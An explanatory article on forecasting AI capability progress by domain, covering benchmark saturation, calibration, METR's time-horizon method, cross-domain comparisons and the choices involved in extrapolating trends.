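# Forecasting AI Progress Domain by Domain, and Updating After Surprises

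## What is being forecast, and what counts as a surprise

Forecasting AI progress means stating in advance, with probabilities, what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. The pace of progress differs greatly between fields. In July 2025, the best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was 6.3% (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). About fourteen months later it was 98%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Driverless cars, by contrast, reached the public years after the dates their developers had announced.

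A forecaster who covers several fields has two tasks. The first is to estimate progress in a single field, such as how good AI systems will be at coding in one year or three, and to give a range of plausible answers. The second is to decide which forecasts to change when results arrive, and by how much. Someone who greatly underestimated progress in mathematics has to revise that forecast and consider whether to revise the ones for coding and driving as well. Both tasks need a few terms with fixed meanings.

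### Domains, benchmarks and scores

A domain is a family of tasks that use similar skills and can be measured together, such as coding, competition mathematics or driving. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of convenience, but they matter because a model can lead in one domain and trail in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on two indices from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

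A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The "state of the art" is the highest published score on a benchmark at a given date. The tasks are sometimes revised, however. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, so the 6.3% and the 98% above refer to somewhat different sets. Test conditions also vary. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) tailored to its provider. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

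Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. This happens gradually. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the easy items stop separating systems first, so the share of items that still do shrinks as the benchmark ages. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's observed ceiling. Where only the first condition holds, it uses the term stagnation. Something like stagnation occurred on FrontierMath Tier 4 when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro held the record at 13%. In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it led the runner-up by one problem out of 48, which is well within chance, and most of the problems remained unsolved. Saturation is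 also different from reaching the human level, since systems can pass that level and still differ measurably from one another.

Akhtar and colleagues class 29 of 60 language benchmarks as having high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or higher. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. It equals 1 when the two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its error.

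That count needs some care because the index measures only how closely the top systems' scores cluster, so a benchmark on which progress has stalled can also score high. The index also depends on how noise is estimated. By default, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 500-question test on which the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, this default gives an index of 0.92 (very high saturation), while counting all 500 questions gives 0.17 (low). Akhtar and colleagues found that changing this setting barely alters the ranking of benchmarks, but that fewer than one in five stay in the same saturation category.

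AI systems can also saturate a domain's benchmark while problems in that domain remain unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required every proof to be checkable by computer. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

For quantities with no ceiling, forecasters often quote a doubling time, which is how long exponential growth takes to double the quantity. If a quantity grows by a factor g over a period t, its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln g. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. It grew by a factor of nearly 4.8 in twelve months, so its doubling time was a little over five months. A percentage score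 cannot keep doubling for long, because four doublings would take a score of 6.3% past 100%.

### Four things that people forecast

A forecast about "AI in coding" might concern any of four things:

- a benchmark score, meaning the best result on a named test;
- a capability on real tasks, meaning what a system can do with the work that the test stands for;
- deployment, meaning the use of that capability in products and workplaces;
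- an economic effect, meaning a change in revenue, output, wages or employment.

People often infer practical progress from gains in test scores, but this inference is unreliable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a higher score is decent evidence of a better system, but that the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the system has improved at what one cares about. An autopilot may be useless until its score is within a fraction of a percent of perfect, whereas any success rate above zero may be transformative for scientific discovery. The same ten-point gain could therefore matter very little or a great deal.

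Benchmark tasks may also be tidier than real work. RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research skill, consists of seven machine-learning problems with clear feedback. Epoch AI notes that actual AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel, and concludes that a good result on RE-Bench does not imply that AI research can be automated.

The later steps also bring delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A system may exist inside the company that built it for some time before law, regulation or strategy allows wider use. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread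 much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the lag seen with electricity should not be assumed to hold for every technology.

Two forecasters can therefore appear to contradict each other and both be right. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. AGI here means, roughly, a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The researcher is forecasting what AI will be able to do, while the economist is forecasting its effect on the economy.

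Economic effects can come sooner than expected. In a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, 421 participants forecast several benchmark scores and other indicators for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's review of the results, the median forecasts were mostly close for benchmarks but far too low for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion against a forecast of $16 billion. Revenue is only one economic measure, though, and companies can sell a great deal before national productivity changes.

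### What a usable forecast contains

A usable forecast has a resolvable question, a date and a probability distribution.

A question is resolvable if people who disagreed beforehand would agree afterwards on the answer. A question about the best score on a benchmark therefore needs to name the benchmark's version, the test conditions and whose results count. It also helps to say how the question will be resolved if the measure is discontinued. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no answer.

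"When will AGI arrive?" is an even harder question. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. According to Live Science, the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that saturating their benchmark does not prove AGI. There would be no obvious way to settle a bet on "AGI by the end of 2026". Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing narrower criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Wording alone can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

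The date matters because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. Someone who says that driverless cars are coming, but not when, can repeat the claim for decades.

The probability distribution shows how likely the forecaster thinks each range of outcomes is. For a yes-or-no question, it is a single probability. For a score or a sum of money, a median and a few other percentiles are usually enough. For example, the forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that the outcome will be no higher than the 95th percentile.

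### When an outcome is a surprise

A surprise is an outcome in the tails of the distribution that a forecaster stated beforehand. The cutoff for the tails is a convention, and a reasonable choice is anything below the 5th percentile or above the 95th.

The revenue question shows why the distribution is necessary. Epoch AI's review gives the median forecast without the ranges around it, so suppose two forecasters both chose a median of $16 billion. The first was 90% sure that the true figure would be within a factor of 1.6 of the median, and the second was 90% sure that it would be within a factor of 2.5. Suppose also that both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that grows by multiplication.

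| | Median | 90% interval | Percentile of the actual $30.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | $16 billion | $10 to $26 billion | 99th |
| Second forecaster | $16 billion | $6 to $40 billion | 88th |

On the logarithmic scale, the outcome lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the first forecaster's median and about 1.2 above the second's. The first forecaster had given roughly one chance in eighty to a figure that high, and has good reason to ask what went wrong. The second had given it one chance in eight, so this was a mild miss of a kind that anyone who makes many forecasts will see often.

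They gave the same point estimate and saw the same outcome. A point estimate alone is not enough to judge whether an outcome is surprising, because it doesn't specify how large an error would be surprising. A forecast of "$16 billion" is almost certain to be wrong by some amount, whether the true figure is $17 billion or $30 billion. For the same reason, we know from the survey's result that the median was too low by a factor of nearly two, but not how far the outcome lay outside what the participants had thought possible.

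Yes-or-no questions need the same care. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate. It may have been one, since participants' written reasons point to a specific mistake about how much models could help non-experts. But the outcome alone is weak evidence of an error, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

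### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. About 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur, and about 90% of outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals. Even good forecasters are therefore surprised sometimes, and someone whose 90% intervals never miss is making them too wide.

A single outcome cannot establish calibration. Suppose one forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, and another's contain it only 60% of the time. On any one question both will probably be right, and a hit is only 1.5 times as likely from the first forecaster as from the second. A miss is more informative, since it is four times as likely from the second, but the first still misses one time in ten. Over twenty independent questions the difference becomes fairly clear. The first forecaster has only about a 1% chance of getting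 14 hits or fewer, and the second has about a 13% chance of getting 15 or more.

Questions about AI are rarely independent. If one new training method raises scores in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same year, a forecaster who did not expect it may miss on all three, and those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Similarly, twenty questions that resolve in the same December provide less evidence than twenty spread over a decade.

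Calibration may also fail to transfer from one kind of question to another. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster can be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a given test by a given year, but poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. The second kind of question has no set of agreed outcomes to check forecasts against. Forecasts for single domains are easier to check because many resolve within a year or two, so a forecaster can build a track record while the forecasts are still useful.

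## Putting different domains on one scale

To compare progress in mathematics with progress in driving or computer use, a forecaster needs a unit that means the same thing in each domain. Percentage scores don't provide one. In 2025, the record on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research mathematics, was 6.3%. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People complete about 73% of OSWorld tasks and take a median of about 112 seconds per task, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. These tasks are far easier than Tier 4 problems, so the higher percentage doesn't show that AI was better at using a computer than at mathematics.

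A score depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the system. If a test's designers add easy items, every system's score rises, although no system has improved. The score from random guessing also varies by test. It is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and almost nothing on a test that asks for a written answer.

As Lewis argues, even on a single benchmark, scores rank systems more reliably than they show how far apart the systems are. A ranking is enough to choose a model, but measuring how fast AI is progressing, or whether progress is speeding up, requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress.

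METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed human working time as a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

### The time horizon and its formula

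To measure a horizon, METR first estimates how long its tasks take people. For most tasks, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

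The curve is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, or how strongly length affects success. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of t adds β to the exponent, which multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so this factor is about 1.8.

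Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the odds of failure are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, and the system would score about 23% on a benchmark of 4-hour tasks. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the system would score about 77% on a benchmark of 15-minute tasks. The horizon estimated from either benchmark is meant to be 60 minutes.

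The formula also gives horizons for other levels of reliability. For an 80% chance of success, the odds of failure have to fall from 1:1 to 1:4. That takes ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Real systems show a similar gap. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.56.

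A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work alone. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Combining separate short tasks also doesn't make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

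The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a particular two-hour task may therefore be far from 50%.

Critics object that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, argues that the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. He wants to see results at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, that they would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Under the formula, the system with a one-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of about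 18 seconds.

How much this objection matters for a forecast depends on whether β stays constant. If it does, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate. If horizons double every four months, systems that can do tasks of a given length at 50% reliability would take about nine months to reach 80% on them and about two and a half years to reach 99%. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels. This is plausible but untested, so the two-and-a-half-year figure is an extrapolation.

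The shape of the curve is also an assumption. If a long task consists of many steps and the system has the same chance of failing at each, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. METR credits this point to the philosopher Toby Ord. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a 4-hour task 6% of the time, compared with 23% on the logistic curve, and its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes instead of 12. Two forecasters who agree on the 50% horizon can therefore differ by a factor of nearly four on the chance that the system completes a task four times as long.

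### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's own tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its July 2025 paper, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, extended the method to other fields. METR selected nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human times and find public scores for many leading AI systems, and ran almost no new experiments.

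The human times came from sources of very uneven quality. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, supplied some of them himself.

| Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| METR's own software and research suite | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for about 24 of 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who already knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Kwa's rough medians from his own practice: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
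| MATH (contest mathematics) | Kwa's own attempts at sample questions, of which he got 24 out of 28 right |
| Mock AIME (harder contest mathematics) | A division of the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, with an adjustment for difficulty |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld (computer use) | The length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Public recordings of people doing the tasks |
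| Video-MME (questions about videos) | The length of the video |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

For some benchmarks, METR also corrected for human failures. If only some people can do a task, the time taken by those who succeed understates its difficulty. METR therefore used the total time people would need if they attempted the task one after another until somebody succeeded. On OSWorld, where people succeed about 72% of the time, this multiplied every task's estimated length by about 1.4.

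Results for individual tasks, or for separate groups of easy and hard tasks, can be used to estimate both h and β by finding the values that make those results most likely. But most public leaderboards give only one percentage for the whole benchmark, which is not enough to determine two unknowns. In those cases, METR assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and searched for the value of h that made the average predicted score match the actual score. It also allowed for guessing, so the predicted score on a four-option question never falls below 25%.

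Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks take people 15 minutes, a third take an hour and a third take 4 hours. With β at 0.6, a system that scores 40% has a horizon of about 34 minutes. If the true β were 1.2, the same score would imply about 39 minutes, so the choice of β hardly matters here. For a system that scores 90%, however, the horizon is about 19 hours with a β of 0.6 and about 7 hours with a β of 1.2. Both figures are well beyond the longest task on the test, so they depend heavily on the assumed β.

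METR found this error in practice. On its own suite, the shortcut and the full method differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. On LiveCodeBench the true β is much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut converted the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a horizon that was much too long and made the trend look steeper than it was.

METR found that horizons for coding, contest mathematics and science questions clustered at roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Its original software suite was in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months, so the trend that had made the time horizon well known was not unique to that suite. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. For Tesla's driving software, METR used the distance between driver interventions, which doubled only about once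 every 20 months. METR saw no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

These values are from the first half of 2025, and systems have since far exceeded them. The comparison is still useful because it separates a domain's level from its rate of progress. Computer use trailed the leading cluster by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, which takes nearly two years at one doubling every four months. METR accordingly described it as about two years behind. If both keep improving at the same pace, the gap will stay at two years.

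A difference in pace has much larger consequences. In three years, a horizon grows by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, at 3 doublings a year, and by a factor of 2^1.8, or about 3.5, at 0.6 doublings a year. If two domains started with equal horizons, the faster one's would end up almost 150 times as long as the slower one's. Within the leading cluster, a doubling time of 6 months gives a factor of 64 over the same period and one of 2 months gives a factor of about 260,000, so a forecaster who knows only that a domain belongs to this cluster can say very little about where it will be in three years.

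The nine benchmarks are also a poor sample of human work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make fast growth look more universal than it is. Progress can differ widely even between tasks that look similar, as when computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

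### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR tested this using β, which measures how quickly a system's odds of failure rise as tasks get longer. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the systems, meaning that doubling a task's length raised their odds of failure by less than 28%.

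Video questions failed the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The score fell by 14 points while video length grew by a factor of several dozen, which implies a β of only about 0.15. On that trend, the score would not drop to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. A horizon that long would suggest a far more capable system than the one METR was looking at.

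One possible explanation was that long videos contain much irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran the smaller model GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. Success fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, a result consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the reasoning. Someone connecting two moments in a film faces much the same question whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours. A person can also skip ahead in a video, so its running time isn't a good measure of human effort either.

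Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where METR found no significant relationship between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble other software tasks on which human time does predict success. A forecaster should therefore check whether each proposed measure of difficulty predicts success, even in a domain where a different measure has worked. If it doesn't, the plain percentage score is more informative than a time horizon based on that measure.

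The relationship between length and difficulty can also fade as systems improve. Among the science questions in GPQA Diamond, longer ones were clearly harder for the older GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a benchmark saturates, few failures remain from which to estimate a horizon, and those may depend on something other than length, such as errors in the answer key.

The scale is uneven even on METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.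 This may explain some of the rapid growth in horizons in earlier years. It also casts doubt on the 12-minute figure in the worked example, because a small change in the required reliability could move the horizon a long way within the flat range.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in how hard they are for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives success rates for agents on the company's own research work. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But in a breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. All of this work is AI research, so a single horizon for that domain would hide most of the variation.

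### Whose time counts, and how well anyone knows it

An hour of human work is also not a fixed unit, because people work faster on projects they already know. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. The times for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who knows the code, so a two-hour horizon on that benchmark is not quite the same achievement as a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks.

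Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. But his benchmark figures are projections from a general capability index, and he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also notes that a specialist might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people who set the official times. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times, so his evidence supports a real shortfall, but a much smaller one than the original ratios suggest.

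Many human times are estimates rather than measurements. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the enlarged version of its suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. Cost is a large part of the reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The cost of measuring the next set of tasks this way roughly doubles each time the horizon doubles.

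Errors in human times affect the level of a horizon more than its growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every system's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

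An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who attempted which task, which could settle the question.

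### The latest horizons, and where the tasks run out

Since 2022, the time horizon on METR's software tasks has grown from seconds to hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. The horizon was 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, before it moved to a larger set of tasks.

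The figure for Opus 4.6 came with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the system fails. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take longer than that, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few consistent failures, METR could tell that the horizon was long but could not put a useful upper limit on it. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be real or a statistical artefact.

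When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned on the page that measurements "above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A reading above 16 hours on that suite depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, as the 90% score did in the invented benchmark.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press coverage reporting that recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A rough check gives a similar pace. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, and reaching 40 hours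 by September 2026 took 4.7 doublings, or one about every three and a half months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so "about a week" is best read as an order of magnitude.

METR also added tasks whose answers a computer can't check. It asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who knew only how long such work takes people, and that the leading systems had a time horizon of about a week, could easily have expected better results.

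## Extending a benchmark trend, and how the extension fails

A simple way to forecast a benchmark score or a time horizon is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and reading future values off it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep only the results that set a record when they came out. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. Otherwise, small and cheap models drag the line down.
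2. Choose a scale, such as percentage points, log-odds or the logarithm of the time horizon.
3. Choose a window, meaning how far back the data should go.
4. Fit a straight line to the results on that scale.
5. Extend the line to the date in question and convert the answer back to ordinary units.
6. State an interval that covers both the scatter of past results and doubts about the earlier choices.

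Steps 4 and 5 are mechanical, but the others take judgement, and reasonable choices can produce very different forecasts from the same data. The records used in step 1 also tend to slightly overstate true ability on a small test, because when several systems are about equally good, the one with the luckiest run takes the record.

### Choosing a scale

Suppose the best score on a test rose from 5% to 20% in the past year. Extending the trend in a straight line adds another 15 points and gives 35% for next year. Extending it in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, gives 54%. The odds of success rose from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, and another rise by the same factor takes them to about 1.2:1.

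| Past year | Next year on a straight line | Next year in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 35% | 54% |
| 50% to 80% | 110% | 94% |

In the second row, the odds went from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%), so the next step is 16:1, or 94%. A straight line through the scores would give 110%, which is impossible.

Extending a trend in a straight line or in log-odds gives nearly the same forecast in the middle of the range. A score that went from 45% to 55% would next reach about 65% either way. The forecasts differ much more near the ends, and the gap widens with time. Two years after reaching 20%, the test that started at 5% would stand at 50% on the straight line and at 85% in log-odds.

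A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. Pimpale and colleagues assume this shape for all their benchmarks. It suits tests with mostly medium-difficulty items and a few very easy or very hard ones.

The calculation above also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which is often untrue. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score of 40% means the system knows the answer to about a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, the highest attainable score is about 90%. A system at 81% has then reached nine-tenths of that maximum, and its odds are 9:1 rather than about 4:1. A forecaster who ignores the faulty keys will expect gains that the test cannot show.

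Log-odds also magnify the effect of luck when scores are low. The record on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 was 6.3%, or 3 correct answers out of 48. With one fewer correct answer, the odds would have been about a third lower, and any trend starting from that point would have looked steeper.

### Choosing a window and an interval

A time horizon has no ceiling, so forecasters usually plot its logarithm, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate. They must still choose how much history to include. The table that METR published in January 2026 gives three doubling times for the same measure, depending on the starting year. The last two columns below project the horizon forward at each rate from 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

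| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the longest window gives tasks of less than two working weeks and the shortest gives tasks of about nine working months.

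A long window averages out the luck of individual releases, but it includes years in which developers used different methods. A short window reflects current methods but contains so few records that one unusual model can change the slope. The period since 2024 also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The 89-day trend will overshoot if reasoning models were a one-off gain, and the 196-day trend will fall short if similar gains keep coming.

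So far, the shorter windows have given better forecasts. In a note for METR (2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its publication. The paper's seven-month doubling time implies growth of 2.4 times over that period. By September 2026, roughly ten months after Opus 4.5 came out, the leading systems could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Extrapolating from the three windows would have given 15, 26 and 55 hours for that date, so the outcome lies between the forecasts from the two shorter windows. This is a loose check, because the newest horizons were measured on a different set of tasks.

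The forecast's interval has to reflect the choice of window as well as the scatter of the data. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Over two years, that range alone gives horizons from about 120 to 600 hours. It covers uncertainty about the sample of tasks and runs but not about the window. The three windows together span 70 to 1,570 hours. A forecaster can allow for this by giving each window a probability and combining the resulting distributions.

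Intervals for dates are usually lopsided. Suppose a target is six doublings away and the best guess is three doublings a year, with a plausible range of two to four. Reaching the target would take two years at the central pace, a year and a half at the fastest, and three years at the slowest. Pimpale and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their forecasts. Their best guess for when AI agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

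A trend can also go out of date within months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied growth from 2.8 times a year to 5.9 times. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

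AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend. Two results above the trend line could reflect a single jump about as well as a lasting change of pace. The models also did well on longer simulated attacks, so the improvement was not confined to one set of short tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

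### The dispute over exponential growth

The three windows give different rates, but all rest on the assumption that growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling-off about equally well. They took METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint, and then flattens. METR had reported that such a curve put the midpoint far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

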